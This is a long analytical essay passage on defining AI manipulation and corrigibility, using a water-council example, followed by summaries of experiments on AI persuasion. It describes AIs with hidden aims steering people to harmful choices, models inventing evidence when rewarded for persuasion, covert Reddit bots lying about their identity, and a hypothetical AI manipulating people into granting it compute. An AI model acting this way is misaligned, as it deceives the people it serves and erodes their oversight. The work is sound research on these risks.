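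A definition of manipulation based on people's interests works better if it counts making up one's own mind as one of them. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a cruder version, in which persuading you of something for your own good is counsel, and persuading you of something that is bad for you and good for me is manipulation. Under that version, an adviser that tricked the council into an excellent contract would have counselled it. The better version requires someone to say how much making up one's own mind matters compared with clean water or lower bills.

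### Byrnes on free will

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Even plain facts can change what people are trying to do, so a useful adviser can hardly avoid changing people's aims. He adds that our choice of words for influence partly depends on whether we approve of it. We tend to say "counsel" when we do and "manipulation" when we don't, and people who are good at changing what others want usually describe themselves as inspiring.

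He also claims that the everyday concept of manipulation depends on a false picture of the mind. When we watch someone reach for a cup of coffee, we can't predict each movement of the hand, but we can predict that the person will drink it. We explain this by saying that the person wants coffee, and we treat the want as a starting point with no cause. In this picture, an action is free if it starts with the person who performs it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action to Bob's will and regard Ahmed as his instrument.

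Byrnes objects that wants have outside causes too. People feel slightly less free when they notice one, such as when they learn that a hormone from an empty stomach is making them want food. He worries that an AI that understood people very well would have no use for the concept of manipulation, even if its makers had trained it to avoid manipulating anyone. He compares the concept to the impression that the moon follows us as we walk. Someone who plans lunar missions can have that impression but won't use it to calculate a trajectory.

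Several readers thought this went too far. One described deception without mentioning free will, as a case where one party tells another something false and the other acts on it in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Another invoked compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes. Byrnes answered that an everyday idea can be muddled even when a similar, well-defined idea captures much of it. He had meant to show that we can't assume such a definition exists.

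The replies weaken the argument from free will, but his main difficulty doesn't depend on it. We can describe deception in terms of preferences because the victim's preferences stay the same, so we can see whose preferences the lie served. A councillor who starts to care more about families and less about jobs has one set of preferences before the conversation and another after it. A definition of manipulation would have to specify which set counts even if her will had no causes.

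### Comparing her with what she would have been anyway

Max Harms, Potham's co-author, suggested in 2024 comparing what people value after an AI has acted with what they would have valued if it had done nothing. His formula multiplies how much the AI has increased a person's power over outcomes by how similar the person's likely values are in the two cases, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

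Suppose honest briefings add 10 to the councillor's power and leave her values alone, for a score of 10 × 1 = 10. A year of steering might add 15 to her power but leave her values only half as similar to what they would have been, for a score of 15 × 0.5 = 7.5. The AI would therefore do better to brief her honestly. Harms includes similarity of values in the score because an AI scored only on her power would reshape her values whenever this made her more powerful.

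Under this rule, nobody has to say which values are good, but it discourages good changes in people's values along with bad ones. Harms accepts that the rule would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy, and calls it a stopgap. Byrnes objected that even facts change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only what people value for its own sake. An AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection.

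If the councillor always cared about families losing their water, the adviser may give her the figure, because it changes only her plan. If the figure would make her care about them more, the rule counts against giving it, even if she would be grateful for it. An adviser that followed this rule strictly would poorly serve anyone still working out what matters.

The rule also fails when someone else tries to manipulate her. If a newspaper campaign would change her values if the AI did nothing, those changed values become the baseline, and the AI scores badly for protecting her. Harms accepted this and suggested a shorter comparison, such as with what she would value if the AI froze for a minute. The AI could then help her resist the campaign if she asked. But the comparison would restart each minute, so a year of very small changes might never produce a noticeable penalty. He has since reported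 more serious flaws in the whole formula.

### Comparing her with what she would conclude on reflection

Under the more demanding standard that Byrnes considers, the baseline is instead the conclusion the councillor would reach after ideal reflection, and moving her away from it counts as manipulation. Christiano, replying to Armstrong, similarly suggests asking how "some idealized deliberative process" would judge what an AI does.

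This deals well with the missing figure. Given time, the councillor would have found out that the operator would cut off 600 households, so hiding the figure takes her further from her own considered view. Unlike Harms's rule, it also allows her to learn philosophy. Its implications are less clear when the figure changes her priorities, because nobody knows whether she would put jobs or families first after perfect reflection.

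Byrnes also worries that a person who really had infinite time to think might go mad, and that reflection might not lead everyone to true beliefs or to conclusions we would be glad of. He adds that an AI that served the ideal councillor might disobey the actual one, so it would not be corrigible today. One of his readers thinks people have contradictory desires that no amount of reflection would make coherent.

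The result may also depend on the order in which she learns the facts. Another commenter gives a simple model in which each experience moves a person half as far as the one before. Suppose the adviser tells her six true and moving facts, three about families and three about jobs. If she hears the family facts first, she moves 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 towards families and then 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 back, and ends up about 0.77 towards families. If she hears the same six facts with the job facts first, she ends up about 0.77 towards jobs.

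That commenter describes a proposal from researchers at ARC, a group that studies AI alignment, which tries to allow for this. An AI would act only if the person's possible future selves, taken together, would approve, including those who would exist if it had acted differently. The councillor's view, averaged over every order of the six facts, stays where it started, so the adviser gains nothing by choosing the order. But suppose one overwhelming experience would move her a full point towards families and no such experience would move her towards jobs. Giving equal weight to the selves who had it and the selves who didn't would move her half a point. Other weights would give other answers, and choosing between them takes a judgement. The commenter expects the scheme to break down for extremely intelligent systems.

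Christiano also offers a practical test, in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants the user to believe something, the user can object, and a corrigible AI will stop. An AI that wanted to carry on would have to lie, and then lie again in answer to each follow-up question, which would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong replies that a manipulative valet could truthfully answer that he was helping his employer write the will as well as possible.

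Another critic imagines an AI that answers every question honestly but has a biased understanding of moral philosophy. Its arguments are persuasive because it has tried to make them clear. The user accepts them, then judges the next conversation by slightly different values. Small errors could add up, with nothing to pull the user back. Christiano replies that people who reflect alone make moral mistakes too, and that an AI should change their values only in the ways they want. He thinks changes in work, schooling and religion over the last few centuries may have altered people's values, without their endorsement, more than AI will. The critic was asking only for an AI that is as good at moral questions as it is at science and persuasion, not for one that never makes moral mistakes.

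### Having no stake in the final opinion

We could instead require the adviser to inform the councillor without caring how she votes. This matches a common intuition about honest advice, and it rules out hiding the 600 figure to get her to vote yes. Byrnes sees much merit in this requirement but rejects it because he wants AI systems to explain difficult and surprising discoveries, and he doubts that anyone can do this without caring whether the listener understands.

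A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and finds another way to explain the point. Likewise, if the councillor thinks the 400 households were all holiday homes, the adviser should notice and correct her. The adviser is then planning to produce a particular belief, and since her beliefs affect what she wants, it is partly planning what she will want.

Engineers have tried to build in this kind of indifference with a method called causal indifference, which makes a system plan as though its actions couldn't affect whether people tell it to stop. Carey and Tom Everitt explain that such a system has no incentive to influence the instruction, but also no incentive to inform people properly. An adviser built this way might never mention the disconnections.

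A reader of Byrnes suggested a compromise, in which the AI tries to make people understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't try to change the conclusion they draw. The adviser would make sure the councillor understood both the 400 and the 600, then leave her alone, even if she voted out of prejudice. This is probably the most useful of these rules for someone who writes briefings. But it works best when everyone agrees on which evidence is relevant. Another reader observed that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand the evidence properly. The adviser could tell the councillor thousands of true things about water, and to choose among them it has to decide which of her concerns to serve.

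### Forbidding inappropriate influence

Carey and Everitt try to define control exactly for a single decision, whether to shut an AI system down. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, which means that it shuts down whenever the person asks it to.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, which means that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be worse off if the system continues.
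- It is cautious, which means that shutting it down would do no harm on balance.

Without the caution requirement, an operator could protect itself from shutdown by getting rid of every engineer who could run the pumps by hand, because even a vigilant council would then not dare to ask for one.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions does the person no harm on balance. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a version of Turner's idea that an AI should still suit its overseers if their goals turn out to differ. Under this version, the system does at least as well for the overseers as shutting down would, even if their wishes change, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

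One example shows why it isn't enough for people to get what they want. A chatbot manipulates its user into giving a distorted instruction, works out from it what the user really wanted, and does the opposite of what the user said. It shuts down whenever it should, but it would have failed if the user had simply wanted it to obey.

In the councillor's case, the adviser and the operator can be treated as one system, and a no vote as a request to shut it down. Suppose the operator would help poor families but eliminate public jobs. If the councillor truly values the help at 3 and the jobs at 2, going ahead is worth +1 to her, and her yes vote is vigilant. If she values the help at 2 and the jobs at 3, going ahead is worth −1, and the same vote after the same conversation is a lapse that the adviser should have prevented. So nobody can tell whether the adviser met the definition without knowing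 the councillor's true values.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and call vigilance and caution "value-laden". They also see the same awkward consequence as Armstrong, that engineers who knew someone's true values could build a system to pursue them directly and would have much less need for instructions. The definition also leaves some manipulation possible. A system could manipulate people's moods, or their instructions about other matters, if it did enough good at the same time. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

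They defend the definition as a goal to work toward. Engineers could get closer to vigilance without a full account of anyone's values, for example by having AI advisers argue against each other, training a system to explain the consequences of its plans, or using lie-detection tools. But the guarantee requires certainty, and they expect existing methods to fall short in some cases.

A later definition has a similar gap. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid "proper" goal updates or shutdown. To apply this definition to an AI that talked its trainers into an update, we would need to know whether that update was proper.

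### Whether intelligence itself requires a definition

These failures don't prove that no definition exists, and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in reply to Byrnes that one probably does. A general intelligence solves a hard problem by splitting it into smaller ones, and a natural design would hand each one to another copy of the same problem-solver. Any copy could do its own job better by replacing another copy's goal with its own, but if the copies did this freely, the system would never finish anything complicated. So a working general intelligence must have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating each other, and different intelligences might all arrive at the same one. Wentworth admits that his argument doesn't identify that method.

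Byrnes doubts that minds contain separate parts of this kind. Someone drying a wet sweater to look nice tonight keeps that goal in mind throughout, and so doesn't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth replied that people often do get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. Another reader thought there was something to explain whichever of them was right. People set reminders to buy food, but they never consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. They plan around their later selves without exploiting them in every way they could.

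Even if Wentworth is right about how the parts of a mind manipulate each other, his account might not be much use to a councillor. The whole mind gives each part its goal, so another part manipulates it by changing that goal. A rule against this would look much like Harms's. But nobody assigned the councillor her goals, and she is entitled to change them. Byrnes raises a similar point against a proposal by Jacob Cannell, which he reads as hoping that an AI would learn from its own case what it means to avoid manipulation. An AI that only wanted paperclips would resist any attempt to make it want something else. Unlike people, it wouldn't be trying to discover what it wanted.

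### Learning the line from people

Most people can recognise manipulation fairly well without a definition, so an AI might learn from their judgements. Byrnes regards this as giving up on a definition, though that isn't a problem if it works. One of his readers expects it to work well enough if people tell an obedient AI not to influence them in ways they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases for them to decide.

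Another reader was less hopeful. Suppose the AI also slightly prefers a world with more pink ponies. It would look for ways to promote them that its user didn't find manipulative, and it might steer the user away from the question that would expose it. The user would see nothing wrong at any point in the conversation, but would have been appalled to read about it beforehand. The first reader replied that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction would not look for ways around it.

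Byrnes himself worries that the judgements could drift. An AI that learns what is acceptable from human culture also helps to shape that culture, so it could shift the standard a little at a time while complying with it at every step. If the council's adviser asked the members each month whether its briefings were fair, the briefings might gradually change what the members consider fair. Byrnes doesn't know how serious this problem is. An AI that had absorbed human norms might notice the pattern and object to it.

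Asking people in advance would help, but advance consent isn't reliable either, because some people who choose a therapist or a life coach later feel that they were manipulated. One commenter would therefore ask whether people trust the process by which their opinions will change. We usually expect our later opinions to be better informed than our present ones, but not those we would form while drunk. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would want more of it once they tried it. The commenter calls a change "legitimate" if it comes from a process the person would trust, and suggests training a fast AI to predict where a slower, trusted process would lead. Byrnes agrees that "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not manipulative", but thinks it stands for a complicated and still undefined mixture of human wishes.

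### Catching the worst cases

Armstrong doesn't conclude that defining manipulation is pointless. He thinks an AI could plausibly learn to recognise and avoid threats, emotional abuse, trickery and slanted information. Developers could also train it to give accurate answers, and use other AI systems to look for unpleasant facts about whatever it proposes. One of those systems might have alerted the councillor to the 600 households.

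He compares such measures to training wheels and says that, at best, they would turn an AI's influence into a random walk instead of a push towards a goal. That would be a large improvement for the council. If each of 52 weekly briefings moved the members one step in the same direction, they would end the year 52 steps from where they began. If the direction were random each week, they would typically end up about seven steps away (√52 ≈ 7.2), at a point nobody could have planned.

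Partial rules also need much less agreement about people's interests than a full definition. To condemn the adviser for hiding the 600 figure, the council only has to accept that the councillor wanted fewer families to lose their water, without deciding whether she should care more about families or jobs. But the more an AI can achieve with methods that no rule forbids, the less these rules protect people. The extreme case is Armstrong's pleasant hour that convinces anyone of anything, which he supposes without evidence that any AI could do it.

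## What experiments have measured about AI persuasion

Researchers have measured how much an AI can change people's opinions in ten or fifteen minutes. In most of their experiments, people rate how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with an AI or a person who tries to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare the result with a control group that had no such conversation. An effect of 5 points means that the average rating ended up 5 points closer to the persuader's side than in the control group, not that 5% of people changed sides.

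### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against people with proven skill at persuasion. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three covered ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

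The researchers tried to give the human side a good chance. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the top tenth back. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

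| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI systems therefore moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That is a large effect for a 15-minute conversation, but starting views still mattered, and about half of the opponents did not end up supporting the policy.

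AI has only recently become more persuasive than humans. In 2023, Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments on earlier AI systems, with 53,977 participants in total. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found AI and humans equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, although AI did less to change what people intended to do.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect grew by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

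The AI tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits in place, it also made far fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The chat rules also held the humans back, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

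False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. The water council would have a week to check each briefing, much longer than these participants had, but the extra time would help only if somebody used it.

### Money, memory and the missing opponent

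People might report a new opinion to please a researcher, so it helps to see what they do with money. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3p. This shows that the AI could affect behaviour as well as stated opinions. However, people who donate part of a small bonus might still refuse to set up a monthly payment.

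The effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered. Five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also offered people from the donation experiment a new £1 about four and a half months later, and found no lasting effect from the AI or the canvassers.

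The fading of the effect doesn't hinder a persuader who needs agreement only by the next morning, but it matters much more for an adviser that wants to change what a council cares about over a year. Such an adviser could return to the subject every week, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations renew or strengthen the effect.

The participants were also paid volunteers, who earned about £12 an hour. Without pay, many people would probably leave sooner. The persuaders were strangers to them, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than a champion debater.

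Finally, each participant heard only one side. In an election, the other party would reply, perhaps with an equally good AI, and their effects might largely cancel out. The experiments probably overstate what one side's AI could do in an open contest. They better reflect the situation of a council that gets all its briefings from one adviser.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

An earlier project examined why some AI systems persuade better than others. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models included some of the most advanced available in spring 2025.

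A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people almost 3 points more than a 200-word text by the same model, which moved them by 6.1 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from interaction in two American studies, so the gain may depend on how the conversation works.

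The researchers then measured what several changes added to a model's effect:

| Change | Extra effect |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a newer one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
| Sending the most promising of 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
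| Giving it information about the person | 0.4 points |

Researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which of another model's draft replies would change the listener's mind most. With its replies chosen this way, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive system without the restrictions that a large company puts on its models.

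Instructions to use facts worked best. Instructions based on psychological theories, such as "moral reframing" (arguing from the listener's own values) and "deep canvassing" (relying on listening and personal stories), often did worse than a plain order to be persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 8.5 points without personal information, so adding it made the models only about 5% more persuasive. That gain is surprisingly small, given how much people worry about tailored propaganda. But the information consisted of things such as age, party, initial opinion and a short explanation of that opinion. An adviser that had worked with a council for a year would know its members much better.

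An AI may not need to understand a person very well to persuade them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game about the kind of selective honesty that the council's adviser might use. The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. If the target learns too little or too much, it prefers a different policy.

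The researchers first tested persuasion on a simple program that responded only to the relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 model did very well when it could see the program's information and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to find them out by asking. Humans did moderately well in both cases. When the targets were people, o3 did better than the human persuaders, most clearly when it could see the target's knowledge and values or related survey answers. It seems to have persuaded people partly through good rhetoric, which had no effect on the program. Newer models may be better at asking the right questions.

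### Why the persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the claims that the models made in the 2025 experiments, and tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

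The errors appear to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model producing 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of claims it can support, though nobody tested that explanation directly. In a more extreme case, Wei and colleagues' models invented evidence after training that rewarded them only for the juror's belief in guilt.

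The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. They also estimated that nearly 30% of the claims it made would be inaccurate. A company that wanted a truthful adviser would have to check its accuracy separately, because it couldn't count on false claims making the adviser less convincing.

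### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than loyalty to a candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Lin's team told the AI to be respectful, rely on facts and fit its arguments to the person's political preferences. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

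The chatbots shifted attitudes more than traditional political advertising does, according to Science in Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they worked especially well on people who initially opposed the chatbot's position, and factual arguments worked better than talk about a candidate's personality. About a third of the change remained at a follow-up some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a similar share remained after a month, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke.

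According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A real campaign might be more persuasive if it hid this, or hardly anyone might want to discuss an election with a chatbot. Vargiu and Nai were also concerned that the models' uneven knowledge can lead them to spread more errors for one side than for another, even when they are instructed to tell the truth.

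### Arguing with a machine

People may also respond differently to the same argument if they think it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and his co-author had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both groups. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

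Tomaino traces this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind. Many people said that an AI doesn't really hold opinions, or that its makers have fixed its position, so they saw no point in arguing. When people argue back, they also rehearse their own reasons, and without that rehearsal they are easier to persuade. This supports Krook's doubts about labels that identify an AI as a machine, since the council's members might question a labelled adviser less. However, Tomaino's topics were trivial, and councillors who had to defend their vote in public might argue more.

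People's beliefs about a particular AI also affect how persuasive it is. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics if they thought it was politically biased. A councillor who suspected that the adviser's makers wanted the operator to win might also resist the adviser's arguments, including the sound ones.

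### Advisers with a hidden aim

All these experiments measure persuasion without separating manipulation from legitimate persuasion. Counting persuasive techniques doesn't separate them either. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated thousands of everyday conversations with five AI models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. But their list of techniques includes logical argument and encouragement, so almost any helpful answer would count.

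In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine a choice, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel between friends. The researchers designed each choice to have one best option and three harmful ones. One group talked to a neutral version of GPT-4o, and a second to a version with hidden instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option. A third group's adviser had the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

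In the financial choices, participants switched to a harmful option in 28% of cases with the neutral adviser, 61% with the secretly biased one and 60% with the one that also had the tactics. In the emotional choices, the figures were 13%, 42% and 42%. The financial figures come from the paper's results. Its abstract gives 36% for the neutral adviser and 62% for the biased one, but the difference is large either way.

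Most participants still thought the biased advisers were helpful. In the financial group, 13% of those with the biased adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose adviser was given the tactics. The tactics seem to have made the adviser's motive easier to notice without making the adviser more effective.

Comparison with the neutral adviser shows how much of the harm came from the hidden aim and how much from advice in general. The researchers also avoided the dispute about people's interests by deciding beforehand what was good for an imaginary customer. That would be harder to decide for a council choosing between jobs and bills. The participants risked nothing, and they might have been more careful with their own money.

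A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested the Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using small amounts of real money. The researchers gave the model a secret goal, such as getting someone to oppose a policy, choose a riskier investment or prefer one food supplement to another. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, including guilt, fear and false urgency. In another they told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

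These percentages are the share of people who changed sides, among those who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. They are calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI clearly changed opinions on policy and investment. In health, the version without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards, perhaps because its safety training made it repetitive and dull on medical subjects. The effects on behaviour were smaller. About 39% to 40% of people who had talked to the AI about a policy were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who had read the cards. The AI did not clearly increase donations, but it led more people to invest their bonus,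 about 60% to 62% compared with 52%. Results in India often differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

The table compares people who talked with an AI to a control group who read slanted cards, so it can't show how much worse people did than they would have with an honest AI. Sabour's smaller study allows that comparison. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts fair persuasion as well as manipulation.

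They also had another AI look for manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found them in 30% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 9% when it had only the hidden goal, yet the two versions changed about the same number of minds. People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to where it cast doubt on other sources of information or blamed a group of people. The researchers did not adjust these correlations for the number they tested, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Even so, an investigator who searched the council's briefings only for appeals to guilt or fear could easily miss the briefings that changed the vote.

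## Whether persuasion could become strong enough to settle choices in advance

In the experiments that set AI against champion debaters, about half of the people who opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to the AI. To settle one person's choice in advance, a persuader would have to be able to win over nearly everyone who started out opposed. Repeated conversations might achieve this, since six would leave only 2% unconvinced if each won over 48% of those who still disagreed. But the people who hold out longest probably have the firmest views or the best reasons, so later conversations would work less well than the first.

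### How a small effect can decide a large vote

A persuader who wants to win a vote needs much less influence over each voter. Suppose 10,001 residents vote on the water contract, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. A chatbot that they all use then raises each resident's chance of voting yes from 50% to 51%. This changes the vote of about one resident in a hundred, but it makes a yes majority about 98% likely. In a council of nine, the same one-point shift would raise the chance of a yes majority far less.

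| Each voter's chance of voting yes | Chance of a yes majority among 9 councillors | Chance of a yes majority among 10,001 residents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 52% | 98% |
| 55% | 62% | all but certain |
| 80% | 98% | all but certain |

Among the residents, the extra point adds about 100 yes votes. Luck usually moves the total by only about 50 votes either way, because thousands of independent choices largely cancel out. Luck matters much more in a council of nine, so an adviser would have to raise each councillor's chance of voting yes to 80% to be equally sure of winning. But eight of the councillors may have firm views and split four against four, in which case the adviser only has to persuade the ninth.

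The arithmetic assumes a close vote. If each resident had started with a 48% chance of voting yes, the extra point would have left a yes majority only about 2% likely. The arithmetic also assumes that residents decide independently, but a drought or a scandal would sway many of them at once. Suppose such events shift everyone's chance up or down together, with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure). Moving each resident from 50% to 51% then makes a yes majority only about 63% likely, and moving each to 55% makes it about 95% likely. Nobody in the example campaigns for a no vote, either. If an opposing chatbot pushed equally hard, the vote would be even again.

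Residents would still have defeated the contract if they had clearly opposed it, so even a 98% chance of winning doesn't settle the vote in advance. To take that power away from them, the chatbot would have to win from any realistic starting level of support. If support could have been as low as 40%, the chatbot would need to raise it by about 11 percentage points instead of one.

### Little sign of large effects so far

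In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for the effects of AI persuasion in elections and on social media and found almost none.

American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls can miss for many other reasons. Unlike a chatbot, an advertisement also can't answer a viewer's objections.

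Some campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", tried this, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, but few voters seem to want one. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reported that some people in the texting industry expect AI to transform campaigns, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

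Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the easy part, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* similarly criticises researchers for measuring the effect per person and neglecting how many people a message reaches. The total effect is the product of the two, so if 1.7% of voters reply to a chatbot and it wins over a fifth of them, support rises by about a third of a percentage point.

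Reaching people also costs money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, a campaign could persuade 100 of the 10,001 residents for $4,800 to $7,400. It could already have done so for $10,000 by traditional methods, which Chen and colleagues found much easier to expand. Yet elections have not become foregone conclusions, partly because both sides campaign. The chatbots in the study, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Newer chatbots have been more persuasive in experiments.

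According to Tadepalli, foreign influence operations have not achieved much either. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report came out in 2024, and investigators probably catch clumsy operations more often than skilful ones.

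In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) sorts persuasive ability into four tiers: the median person, the median professional at a task such as selling or negotiating, the best humans, and anything clearly beyond the best humans. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people, and by that definition places today's AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. The experiments alone would suggest a higher position, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world.

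One field test points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users, while OpenAI's contractors had rated arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile. The AI also lied, for example by posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks this makes the test more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. However, the forum's users had asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to compete for their attention.

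### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

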